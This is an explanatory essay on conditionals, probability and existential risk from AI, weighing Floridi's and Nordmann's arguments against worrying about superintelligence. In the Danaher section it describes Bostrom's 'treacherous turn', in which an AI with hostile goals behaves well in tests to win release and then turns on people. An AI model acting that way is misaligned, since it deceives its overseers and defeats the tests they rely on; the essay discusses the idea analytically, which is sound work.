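# Improbable preconditions and existential risk: when a feared consequence deserves attention, and how likely an intelligence explosion is

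## What an unlikely "if" does and does not show

A conditional is a sentence of the form "if A, then C". Logicians call A the antecedent and C the consequent, or consequence. Warnings often take this form, as in "if the dam fails, the valley will flood". One well-known warning about artificial intelligence has an intelligence explosion as its antecedent. In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up AI progress so much that years of advances would happen in months or less. People who give the warning argue that humanity could then lose control of the resulting systems, leading to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe.

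People commonly respond by disputing A rather than the link between A and C. They say that the dam is sound, or that an intelligence explosion is improbable, centuries off, or impossible. Sometimes this is a good reply, but sometimes it leaves the danger almost as great as before. Telling these cases apart takes some basic logic and probability theory, though philosophers still argue about some of the foundations.

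### What "if" means

Whether A will happen, whether C will happen and whether A would cause C are separate questions, and a person can be confident about one while doubting the others. A roofer may be sure that a fall would break his leg but think a fall very unlikely this year. He may also think a broken leg somewhat more likely than a fall, because he could break it skiing.

Textbook logic treats "if A, then C" as a material conditional, which is false when A is true and C is false, and true in every other case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) tests this account on the remark "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock".

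| You touch the wire | You get a shock | Material "if" | "If" on the main rival view |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true or false |
| false | false | true | true or false |

If you leave the wire alone, the remark is true on the material reading, even if the wire is dead or is only a piece of string. "If you touch that wire, you will be perfectly fine" is also true. Most people would say instead that it depends on whether the wire was live. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed that thought into a theory, on which the remark is true if you get a shock in the situation where you do touch the wire and everything else is as close as possible to how it really is.

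H. P. Grice defended the material reading in 1967 by arguing that a sentence can be true and still misleading to assert. For example, a man who knows that John is in the pub would be telling the truth, but unhelpfully, if he said that John is in the pub or the library. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) attributes the odd results to cognitive biases and holds that the material conditional properly expresses how A and C vary together, without any causal link.

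These defences look strongest when people are certain about A. They do badly with warnings, because most people who discuss a warning think A is unlikely without being sure that it is false. Someone who expects the Republicans to lose an election may also reject the claim that they will double income tax if they win. She does not seem confused, yet the material reading makes her inconsistent, because the conditional is probably true if its antecedent is probably false. By the same reasoning, anyone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will come would have to count both "if it comes, humanity will die out" and "if it comes, humanity will flourish" as probably true, which makes the material reading useless for thinking about risk.

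Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, gave a better description in 1929 of what people do with an "if". They add A hypothetically to what they already believe, and then ask how likely C looks. The answer is the conditional probability of C given A, which the usual formula expresses as a ratio:

P(C given A) = P(A and C) / P(A)

The two readings can give very different probabilities. Suppose a friend is 90% certain that Sue will not get a job offer, and thinks it only 10% likely that she would decline one. Ramsey's test gives "if Sue gets the offer, she will decline it" a probability of 10%. The material conditional has a probability of 91%, which is the 90% chance of no offer plus the 1% chance that she gets the offer and declines it. A low P(A) on its own therefore does not determine P(C given A), because conditional probability concerns only the cases in which A happens.

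People usually state warnings about the future in the indicative mood, as in "if A happens, C will". Once A has failed to happen, they switch to a counterfactual, "if A had happened, C would have". One of these can be true when the other is false. *Counterfactuals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019) gives a standard example. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false.

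Forward-looking warnings tend to remain true after the switch, though. Suppose a man tells a friend that she will get hurt if she goes into a building. She stays outside, and the roof collapses. He was right, and the fact that she never went in does not count against his warning, which may well be part of the reason she stayed out.

### Adding up the routes to C

How likely C is overall depends on every route that leads to it. The law of total probability adds the routes together:

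P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

In *Logical fallacies as informational shortcuts*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2008) gives an example in which a virus has infected 2% of the emails Jill receives. Her antivirus program blocks 95% of the infected emails and, by mistake, 5% of the clean ones. Blocked infected emails therefore make up 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 of her mail, and blocked clean emails make up 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. The program blocks 6.8% of her mail in total, but only about 28% of what it blocks is infected, so she should check her quarantine folder regularly.

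Suppose somebody tells Jill not to bother because infected mail is rare. That is true, but the program would still block 5% of her mail even if none of it were infected.

If P(A) is small, the probability that A and C both happen is also small, because it cannot exceed P(A), whatever the value of P(C given A). With 2% of her mail infected, infected mail could never have contributed more than two percentage points, even with a perfect program. If an accident has a chance of one in a thousand, the risk of harm through that accident is at most one in a thousand. P(A) limits the total probability of C only when C cannot happen without A.

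Whether C can happen without A depends partly on how one words C. "An intelligence explosion wipes out humanity" requires an intelligence explosion, so if P(A) is tiny, the probability of C is tiny too. "AI wipes out humanity" might also happen through slower progress, or through a war or an engineered disease in which AI played a part. "Humanity dies out" also covers extinction by asteroid. A critic can refute the narrow claim to an audience worried about the broad one, and both may believe they have settled the same question.

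Inferring "not C" from "if A, then C" and "not A" is a fallacy called denying the antecedent. If it rained, the ground is wet, but the ground may be wet even if it did not rain, because somebody may have watered the garden. *Denying Antecedents and Affirming Consequents* (Godden and Zenker, 2015) quotes Aristotle on the converse error, concluding from wet ground that it has rained. He thought people made this error because they treated the relation as reversible, as though "if" meant "if and only if", and the same explanation fits denying the antecedent. Arguments about risk use a softer version: A is unlikely, so C is unlikely. This is also invalid, because C could be likely to happen without A.

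Floridi, who has likened warnings about superintelligent machines to a warning about the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse, thinks the inference is of some use as a quick and dirty shortcut. It leaves out P(C given not A), but gives the right answer when that probability is zero or negligible. It also works tolerably well for a single clean email, since the program lets 95% of clean mail through. Godden and Zenker reply that how well the shortcut works depends on facts nobody has stated. "If it is infected, the program blocks it" contains no information about false alarms, so a reasoner who hasn't looked into them isn't justified in concluding that a clean email will get through.

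They also address a 2012 argument by Stone, which starts from the principle that if A makes C more likely, learning that A is false should make C less likely. This is mathematically correct. When Jill learns that an email is clean, the chance that the program blocked it falls from 6.8% to 5%. But the principle doesn't determine how much less likely C becomes, which is what someone who fears C wants to know.

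*Denying The Antecedent Probabilized* (2014) examines a probabilistic form of the fallacy, with examples like this: if the lights are on, someone is probably at home; the lights are out; so probably nobody is. Whether this holds depends on how often people are at home with the lights off, which speakers seldom state. The paper fills this gap with an assumption of relevance. Someone who offers A (the lights are on) as a reason for C (someone is at home) presumably thinks that C has no better than an even chance without A. If that is right, C is not probable when A is false. That may be enough for a neighbour deciding whether to ring the bell, but it is far too little for assessing a catastrophe, because "probably not" covers everything from one in a billion to 49%.

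Someone who wants to dismiss C because A is unlikely therefore needs to estimate P(C given not A) or explain why C can't happen without A. If the estimate is very low, the dismissal works, but that estimate doesn't follow from the conditional or from A being unlikely.

### When A is judged impossible

Some critics go further and hold that A cannot happen at all. If P(A) is zero, the ratio that gives P(C given A) becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so we can't use the formula to calculate how likely C would be if A happened.

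Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, regards this as a defect of the formula and thinks the question is perfectly good. If a point is picked at random on a perfectly spherical globe, the chance that it lies exactly on the equator is zero, since a line has no area. But if it lies on the equator, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half. The example also shows that an event with probability zero can be possible, because the point could have landed on the equator. Likewise, a fair coin tossed forever could come up heads every time. That sequence has probability zero, but so does every other infinite sequence, and one of them has to occur.

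Hájek concludes that philosophers should treat conditional probability as basic and explain ordinary probability in terms of it. Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reviews the pitfalls of extending conditional probability to conditions with zero probability, and judges such probabilities to be mostly more trouble than they are worth. An awkward fact in Hájek's own discussion is that taking thinner and thinner strips around the equator may not recover the answer for the equator itself, since strips that are wider in the west than in the east give a figure above one half.

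Which side is right makes little difference to the size of a risk, because P(A and C) cannot exceed P(A). When P(A) really is zero, P(C) comes entirely from routes other than A, however one treats the undefined conditional.

Counterfactuals also give odd results when the antecedent is impossible. On the account that David Lewis made standard, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds (ways that things could have been) that contain A and otherwise most resemble ours. If no possible world contains A, then there is none in which A holds and C fails, so the counterfactual is true whatever C is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Thomas Hobbes squaring the circle, which mathematicians have proved impossible with ruler and compass. On this account, "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician" and "If Hobbes had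 squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" are both true.

Vacuists, including Timothy Williamson, accept this. Williamson thinks the second sentence seems false because we rely on a rule of thumb that usually works but fails here. Nonvacuists think some of these sentences are false, and many of them add impossible worlds to the theory to get that result. If the vacuists are right, a warning with a truly impossible antecedent is true but useless, because the matching reassurance is also true.

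That result concerns a very strict kind of impossibility, which critics of a warning seldom have in mind. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and technically possible if people can build it. Logic alone rules out a triangle with four sides. A spaceship that outruns light involves no contradiction, but the laws of physics, as physicists understand them, forbid it. A town on Mars breaks no known law, but nobody can build one at present. Lewis's result doesn't apply to the spaceship, because he counts a world with different laws of nature as a possible world, so a counterfactual about faster-than-light travel can be false.

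A logical contradiction is impossible forever, but a claim of technical impossibility applies only to a particular time. If an engineer shows that nobody can build a certain machine this year, that tells us little about whether anybody will be able to in twenty years. People arguing about new technology easily confuse the two because the word "impossible" is used for both.

An expert's judgement that A is impossible rests on an argument whose premises can be doubted. Ernest Adams, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on indicative conditionals, proved that the doubt about a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. If each premise is 99% certain, two premises leave at most 2% doubt about the conclusion, ten leave up to 10%, and a hundred leave up to 100%, which guarantees nothing about it.

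Some philosophers say that nothing short of a contradiction should be given a probability of zero. Hájek objects that ordinary learning produces zeros all the time, since anyone who has seen a die land odd gives "it landed even" no chance. That is fair for a die, but a claim about what no future machine or experiment can do rests on much longer reasoning. If that reasoning rules out A, the probability of A is at most the chance that the reasoning contains a mistake. When a safety argument rests on difficult physics, the chance of a mistake may well be larger than the accident probability calculated in the argument.

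### What "worrying" can mean

"There is no need to worry about C" is ambiguous. It may mean that C is unlikely to happen, that nobody should spend effort on finding out whether it will, or that nobody should change what they do. One of these can be true when another is false. For example, a woman who finds a new mole on her arm may correctly think that it is probably harmless. She may still book an appointment, because an examination takes little effort and the result could change what she does next. But she would not agree to major surgery on the evidence she has.

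Belief about C should depend only on P(C), but action should also depend on the size of the harm. The usual measure is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one in 500 chance of losing a $400,000 house is an expected loss of $800, while a one in five chance of losing a $100 umbrella is an expected loss of $20. Many people insure the house and not the umbrella, even though they expect to lose an umbrella first. The harm from an existential risk is so large that even a small probability can mean a very large expected loss, although multiplying in this way is contentious when the probability is minute.

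The case for investigating C further depends on how much a study would cost and whether its results could change what anyone does. It can therefore be strong even when C is improbable, and weak when C is probable but everyone already knows what to do. A critic who shows that C is unlikely has given a reason not to expect it, but has not addressed what a study would cost or how large the loss would be.

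The separate routes matter again when deciding what to do, because a precaution usually blocks only one of them. If Jill kept every infected email out of her inbox, the share of her mail that the program blocks would fall from 6.8% to 5%. If she halved the rate of false alarms instead, it would fall to about 4.4%. The rarity of infected mail is a reason for her to put less effort into keeping it out, but not a reason to leave the false alarms as they are.

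## Floridi's Four Horsemen: a true conditional with an implausible antecedent

Luciano Floridi, who thinks denying the antecedent can be a useful shortcut, is also a prominent critic of warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at intellectual work. He set out his case in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), a polemic for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, and repeated it for a wider public in 2016. He describes two rival "churches". Singularitarians believe that superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that it may dominate humanity, and that people now alive must prevent it or make it benign. AItheists believe that computers can never think, so there is nothing to worry about. Floridi thinks both are wrong, but he is much ruder about the Singularitarians.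 His argument against them goes roughly like this:

1. If a superintelligence appeared, humanity would be in deep trouble.
2. If the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared, humanity would be in even deeper trouble, and yet nobody should worry about the Horsemen.
3. Superintelligence is possible only in the sense that the idea involves no contradiction.
4. Nobody has any idea how to begin building one, and the growth of computing power doesn't show that one is coming.
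5. Superintelligence is therefore utterly implausible, and concern about it is laughable.

Floridi first concedes that the "then" really does follow from the "if", and not merely in the sense of the material conditional, where anything follows from a falsehood. In his Financial Times article *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), he even agrees with the physicist Stephen Hawking that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, before bringing in the Horsemen. He therefore sets P(C given A) high, and the rest of his case depends on P(A).

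Floridi also avoids the fallacy of denying the antecedent, because a superintelligence can't dominate humanity unless one exists. He still thinks people may misuse digital technology badly enough to hurt much of humanity and the planet, even without a superintelligence.

### What the comparison shows

We would be in trouble if the Four Horsemen came, but it doesn't follow that we should worry about them. A true conditional is therefore not enough to justify worry, and anyone who defends a warning about AI only by insisting that the conditional is true hasn't answered Floridi's objection.

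But the same pattern fits dangers that people are right to prepare for. Floridi restated the argument in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022), where he contrasted superintelligence with an earthquake, which is a real possibility for somebody in Japan. "If a big earthquake hit Tokyo, the city would be in deep trouble" has the same form as the sentence about the Horsemen. Comparing superintelligence to the Horsemen doesn't show whether it belongs with them or with the earthquake. Readers already feel certain that the Horsemen aren't coming, and they can easily carry that certainty over to AI without noticing that nobody has yet argued for it.

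### Is it a mere logical possibility?

Singularitarians sometimes fall back on saying that superintelligence *could* develop. Floridi agrees, but says that this "could" is very weak. "I could be sick tomorrow" describes a real possibility when the speaker already feels unwell. "I could be a butterfly that dreams to be a human being" is also free of contradiction, but nobody should plan around it. In 2022 he added Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot that orbits the sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that is no reason to believe in it.

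Floridi is right that the absence of a contradiction gives almost no reason to think a scenario is plausible. However, he moves from logical possibility to plausibility without considering physical possibility. Human brains are physical objects that do intellectual work, so the laws of nature allow such objects to exist. It would be surprising if the brain, which evolved under tight limits on size and energy, were the best one possible. The Horsemen have no similar starting point, since nobody has observed even a lesser version of one.

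Whether a digital computer could do the same work is a further question. Floridi objects that nobody seems able to explain how a conscious, intelligent and empathic being might emerge from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. He compares true AI to a calculation that would take longer than the life of the universe, which is logically possible but will not happen. But we can work out how long a calculation would take by dividing the number of steps by the computer's speed, and Floridi gives no such count for AI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a related point against Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that machines can never match people because nobody can perfectly model the human brain. Rapaport replies that they have shown, at most, that it is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that they haven't excluded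 other kinds of theory.

Some replies to Floridi are weaker than this. The Next Web (2016) answered his Financial Times article by pointing out that something that hasn't happened yet may still happen, which is equally true of the Horsemen. A colleague told Floridi that people had once thought flying impossible too, and he answered that the same reasoning would show that people may become immortal. That is a good answer to the argument as stated. But birds showed that heavy objects could fly long before there were aeroplanes, just as brains show that matter can do intellectual work, and there is no comparable example of an immortal person.

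### What standard should a claim of possibility meet?

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, discusses standards with more sympathy for the people who worry. He examines an argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and doesn't discuss Floridi. Critics had suggested keeping an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom replied that an AI with hostile goals might behave well so that people would release it, then turn on them later, which he called the treacherous turn.

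Danaher compares this with a move in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that much suffering seems pointless and so probably is, which counts against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to draw that inference, because God may have reasons we can't understand. Bostrom likewise rejects the inference from "it seems safe" to "it is safe" because people can't follow the AI's reasoning. Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to paralysis, because somebody who finds a child in agony can't be sure that helping is right if the suffering may serve some greater good.

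Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may raise a similar problem, and he considers two opposite conclusions. If an AI can hide its abilities, then one may be doing so already. Perhaps Google's self-driving car, or the quiz-playing system Watson, was biding its time. Danaher suggests that this is absurd, and that a debate in which such scenarios carry weight has an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning that its participants accept too easily that something is possible. On the other hand, people may be bad at imagining what a superintelligence could do. If so, Bostrom isn't worried enough, and researchers should stop developing AI altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, but asks the participants in the debate to say what their standard is.

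He says Bostrom's scenarios concern what would be physically or technologically possible for such a machine, which requires more than the absence of contradiction. In a footnote he adds that an infinitesimal probability of an existential catastrophe doesn't deserve to be taken seriously, but that a probability of 0.05 or 0.1 may be enough, given what is at stake. This leaves open how to treat the wide range of probabilities in between, including one in a thousand.

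The standard also applies to two different probabilities. Floridi asks whether a superintelligence will exist, which concerns P(A). The treacherous turn is about what a superintelligence would do, which concerns P(C given A). Someone could have good evidence that such machines are coming but only bare possibilities about how they would behave, or the reverse.

### "No idea" how to build it

Floridi gives only a short argument that true AI is implausible. He wrote in 2015 that nobody had any idea how to begin engineering it, not least because people understand so little about how their own brains work. He also pointed to the failures of existing programs. In the 2015 Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person, a judge told the programs that a car could not fit in a parking space because it was too small, and asked what was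 too small. The winner of that year's consolation prize replied, "I'm not a walking encyclopaedia, you know." Floridi promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if any program won the contest's gold medal before 16 July 2018, but none did. He chose that date because Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, had said in 2013 that many people in AI expected a machine to pass Turing's test within five years.

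That was fair evidence against superintelligence arriving within a few years, but much weaker evidence about later decades, for which present technical limits are a poor guide. Floridi's remark about brains is also hard to reconcile with his main thesis that machines do tasks well without working as people do. A dishwasher, for example, cleans dishes without imitating a person at a sink. If so, engineers don't need to understand the brain to build a machine that outperforms it.

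This affects what the antecedent is. Floridi (2016), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, quotes I. J. Good, the British mathematician who described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design still better machines, and so on. Good's definition requires only certain abilities, not consciousness or understanding, so a machine could meet it even if Floridi is right that no computer understands anything. Floridi is also right that calling such performance "thinking" would reduce the dispute to one about words, but the danger doesn't depend on which word people use.

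### Turkeys and S-curves

Floridi also attacks predictions based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He borrows a joke from The Economist, which notes that the average turkey weighed 13.2 pounds in 1929 and over 30 pounds in 2014, and concludes that turkeys will be as big as people in 150 years and will dwarf the planet within 6,000. The arithmetic is correct, because at that rate a turkey's weight doubles about every 72 years, reaches nearly 130 pounds after 150 years, and exceeds the mass of the Earth well before 6,000 years.

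Real growth often follows an S-curve instead. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate of a quantity x depends on how close it is to a ceiling K:

growth rate of x = r × x × (1 − x/K)

When x is 1% of K, the last factor is 0.99, and the growth is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. At half of K, growth is half as fast as it would be on an exponential, and near K it stops. So someone who sees only the early part of a curve can't tell whether the ceiling is close or very far away.

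The S-curve argument refutes the claim that progress will go on forever because it has gone on so far. But a warning about superintelligence only requires the ceiling to lie well above human ability, and we can't work out where the ceiling is from the S-curve alone. We can estimate the limit on a turkey's size from biology, since its legs have to carry it, and physics sets a minimum size for transistors. Floridi gives no comparable reason why machine ability should level off below the best humans, and it didn't in his own example of chess, where a phone now beats a master.

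His better objection, in the Financial Times article, is that Moore's law measures computing power, not intelligence. He says his robot vacuum cleaner may get better and cheaper every year, but it will never book itself a holiday. He also says existing systems are no more a step towards true AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. This would be a strong point if he gave a way to tell whether current progress leads towards true AI.

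### How the judgement should change

Chatbots now routinely answer questions like the one about the parking space. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude, guided by one of the company's mathematicians, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Veja's *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer "dominar o mundo"* reports that the proof prompted Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, to say publicly that he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence. According to Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e intelligenza umana, oltre la logica del quoziente intellettivo* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more advanced model can help develop new ones. The proposal makes little sense unless AI can help build AI, the loop that Good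 described.

Floridi warned in 2015 against asking people with money at stake whether a technology is possible. His warning is a reason to discount what company leaders say, but not a proof, which other mathematicians can check. It also doesn't obviously apply to the United Nations' panel of 40 experts. The panel's first report, in July 2026, recognised a danger of losing control of AI, as elDiarioAR's *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA* recounts. However, one of the panel's members, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, regards apocalyptic talk as a problem in itself.

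Bayes' rule says how much such evidence should move somebody who began by thinking A implausible:

odds of A after the evidence = odds of A before × P(evidence given A) / P(evidence given not A)

Suppose a sceptic in 2015 gave superintelligence a chance of one in 1,000, and has since seen three independent developments, each five times as likely if superintelligence is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:999 to 125:999, a probability of about 11%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real developments in AI are far from independent. The clearest difference between the two antecedents is that the odds of the Horsemen coming have not changed, because nothing that has happened since 2015 was more likely if they are coming than if they aren't.

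Floridi could answer that the ratio is close to one for AI too, because he always expected machines to do more and more tasks without understanding them. His recent statements fit that answer. In an early 2025 conversation that Public Seminar published in English, he compared the singularity to astrology and recommended laughing at it, for example by pointing to simple tasks that AI still gets wrong. In October 2026 he told Adnkronos, in *Floridi sull'AI*, that the next systems will be even better but still without understanding. In November, Italpress (2026) quoted him on a "good fear" of AI as an extremely powerful tool. The same month, in an interview that Garcia (2026) republished in Portuguese, he called the theory of an AI apocalypse a sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed.

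Floridi now grants the machines a great deal of ability and still draws the same conclusion. But he previously used their failures as evidence. In 2022 he described the Turing test as a way to check whether AI was getting any closer, and as a very undemanding test that no program had passed. If a failure is evidence against superintelligence, a pass must be evidence for it, because the probability before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after each result. And if nearly everyone expected the failure, it can have lowered the probability only a little, while a pass could raise it a lot. If no performance, however good, could count against his view, it is irrefutable, which is a complaint he makes about the Singularitarians.

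Floridi said in 2022 that he would change his mind if something in current or foreseeable computer science made superintelligence even remotely plausible. He may reasonably say that he is still waiting for evidence of that kind about a machine that understands as people do. But a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis and companies that use AI to develop AI seem to meet his test for Good's machine, even though they don't show that an intelligence explosion is likely.

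### From implausible to laughable

Floridi would need to defend the last step even if his evidence were as good today as it was in 2015. "Utterly implausible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, and he never says which. If deep trouble meant the death of all eight billion people alive, a probability of one in a thousand would give an expected loss of eight million lives, and one in a billion would give an expected loss of eight. Only the smaller risk seems laughable, and not knowing how to build such a machine can't establish a probability that low.

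Floridi himself softened his wording. The blog New Savanna (2017) quotes the conclusion of his Aeon essay, which says that people should not lose sleep over superintelligence, where he had earlier called the concern laughable. The softer claim is easier to defend, since someone can accept it and still think the risk should be investigated. In 2022, however, he criticised experts who say that superintelligence is "not yet" possible, arguing that if they were right, "we should panic. Immediately." This leaves no room for a response between panic and indifference, such as finding out more. He also complains that the whole subject distracts people from poverty, war and climate change, which would be a reason to limit the effort spent on investigating it even if the danger were real.

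## Nordmann's "if and then": does speculation crowd out present problems?

Philosophers were already arguing in the 2000s about whether speculation distracts from present problems. The subject then was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at a scale of billionths of a metre. Its promoters promised thought-reading implants, machines that would build goods atom by atom, and even immortality. Ethicists began to debate whether these would be good or bad. The philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) argued in *If and Then* that they had skipped a step.

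Nordmann accuses some ethicists of "foreshortening the conditional." They start with "if" and a technology that may never exist, move on to a consequence that needs attention now, and end the sentence treating the technology as inevitable. In terms of probability, they have argued only for P(C given A), the probability of the consequence given the technology, but treat it as P(C). He charges them with being credulous about the technology, wasting scarce ethical concern, and asking questions that make no sense.

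### How the "if" disappears

Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to defeat ageing, had said that he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. Nordmann accepts a cautious conditional on this subject: if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question whether withholding immortality was murder. But he says it turns into an accusation, that anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality soon enough to matter is complicit in murder. To get from one to the other, a speaker needs something like these steps:

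1. If people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder.
2. The answer is that it would be.
3. Research will produce the treatment, provided that people support it.
4. Someone who doubts that the research will work is therefore withholding the treatment.
5. That person is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts only step 1. Step 2 answers a question that the conditional only raised, step 3 removes the "if", and step 4 equates doubting that a treatment is possible with refusing to provide it. Keeping a working drug from a dying patient is very different from doubting that the drug will ever work.

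Nordmann wrote the accusation himself, though, and doesn't quote anyone who makes it. De Grey's remark only compares two ways of saving a life. A supporter of the research could also argue, without dropping the "if", that even a small chance of saving so many lives is worth paying for. A critic would then have to dispute the size of the chance or show that the money would do more good elsewhere.

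Nordmann contrasts immortality with the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if present warming trends continue. People responded to that claim by asking whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them, rather than by working out an ethics for life under water. Both questions are about A, and people can investigate them by studying the present world.

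This is a good model for handling a warning, but people also need to think about C to follow it. They check whether the warming will continue because a flood would be terrible. An engineer deciding how high to build a Dutch dyke has to consider a future in which the warming does continue, even while other people try to prevent it.

### Credulity about the antecedent

Nordmann found that the evidence for A was often very thin. For example, in 2006 The Guardian predicted that people would routinely use memory enhancements and brain implants in 30 years. It told readers that this was not at all far-fetched because it was the most conservative of the scenarios people were debating.

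Other writers relied on trends. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, about five letters, four years later, and might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. But almost any curve can be fitted to two measurements. The speed would have reached about 22 letters a minute by 2020 if it had risen by the same amount every year, and nearly 180,000 if it had multiplied by 20 every four years.

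Nordmann also doubted that any trend led from spelling words by concentrating to transmitting thoughts, because nobody had shown that a thought is a physical object in the brain. In 2023, research teams at Stanford and in San Francisco reported implants that let paralysed patients produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of ordinary conversation. These implants decode attempts to speak, not private thoughts, so his distinction holds, but the forecast was closer to the truth than his criticism suggested.

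Nordmann finds the same credulity in enthusiasts and critics. Someone who argues at length that immortality would be terrible has also accepted that it is coming, and makes it more believable to others. He calls such debates "future friendly" even when the participants are morally outraged by the future they describe.

One of the arguments Nordmann criticized was about AI. In 2006 Nick Bostrom wrote that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann took Bostrom to be treating the two outcomes as equally likely merely because nobody could be certain, but Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility. Nordmann was still right that being unable to rule something out, such as Russell's orbiting teapot, is not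 enough reason to take it seriously.

Nordmann adds that people who predict a strange future should produce evidence for it, and he compares those who shift this burden onto doubters with creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that when a catastrophe is possible, the burden should fall more heavily on the people who want to dismiss it. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI.

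Nordmann's and Price's rules conflict less than they seem to, because Nordmann's is good for deciding what to believe about A and Price's is good for deciding what to check.

Nordmann wanted speculative claims checked too. The blog post *Against nanoethics* describes a meeting with him near Edinburgh and lists his recommendations. He wanted historians and statisticians to assess the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claims about exponential growth, and a scientific academy to report on whether machines could build goods atom by atom. He also asked scientists to distinguish in public between what the laws of physics allow and what engineers can build.

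Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who specialises in technology assessment, took a middle position in 2010. Nordmann had allowed philosophers to use improbable scenarios, as Descartes used a deceiving demon, so long as they didn't believe them. Grunwald proposed treating speculative nanoethics in much the same way, and calling it explorative philosophy instead of ethics. Philosophers would use remote scenarios to clarify concepts and examine how much anyone knows about those futures. Practical advice would have to rest on firmer knowledge.

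Grunwald's proposal works well against credulity, because people are less likely to mistake an exploration for a forecast. It helps less when people can prevent a danger only by acting before they have firm knowledge.

### Ethical concern as a scarce resource

Nordmann's second complaint would apply even if ethicists were perfectly clear about the "if". Their time is limited, and he thinks they shouldn't waste it on incredible futures while actual developments need attention. His example is deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors treat tremors and severe depression with electrodes in the brain. It can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch, and he thought talk of thought-controlled machines had drawn attention away from it.

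The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the issue of speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists should focus on maximising what is most valuable rather than on whatever is current or most likely. If an outcome would be bad enough, preparing for it can be worthwhile even when it is very unlikely. She also argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics.

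The editors of a book on nanoethics made a similar argument, that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009) replied in *Mind the gap revisited* that this overlooks the value of whatever else people could have done with the same time. While ethicists discussed the privacy of thoughts, they paid relatively little attention to the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to transform relations between patients, doctors and hospitals.

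The two sides would need to settle how many deaths work on each problem could prevent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100 million people, and an existing hazard will certainly kill 10,000. The expected loss from the catastrophe is 100,000 lives, ten times as large. If a team could reduce the chance of the catastrophe by 0.1% of its present value, it would save 100 lives in expectation. If the same team could prevent 5% of the deaths from the existing hazard, it would save 500, so it should work on the hazard. But if it could reduce the chance of the catastrophe by 1% of its present value, it would save 1,000 in expectation, so it should work on the catastrophe instead.

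Roache is therefore right that a low probability doesn't settle how ethicists should spend their time, and Nordmann and Rip are right that a large expected loss doesn't either. That depends on how much difference the work would make and whether work on one problem takes time away from the other.

### Questions that make no sense

Nordmann's complaint about unintelligible questions concerns human enhancement. He says we would need a standpoint outside our own lives and values to judge whether enhanced people would be better than we are, and we don't have one. He asks whether humanity would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, and wonders whether a crowd of them would start beating one another up. He thinks enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a machine with separate settings for strength, memory and lifespan, and asking whether each setting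 could be higher.

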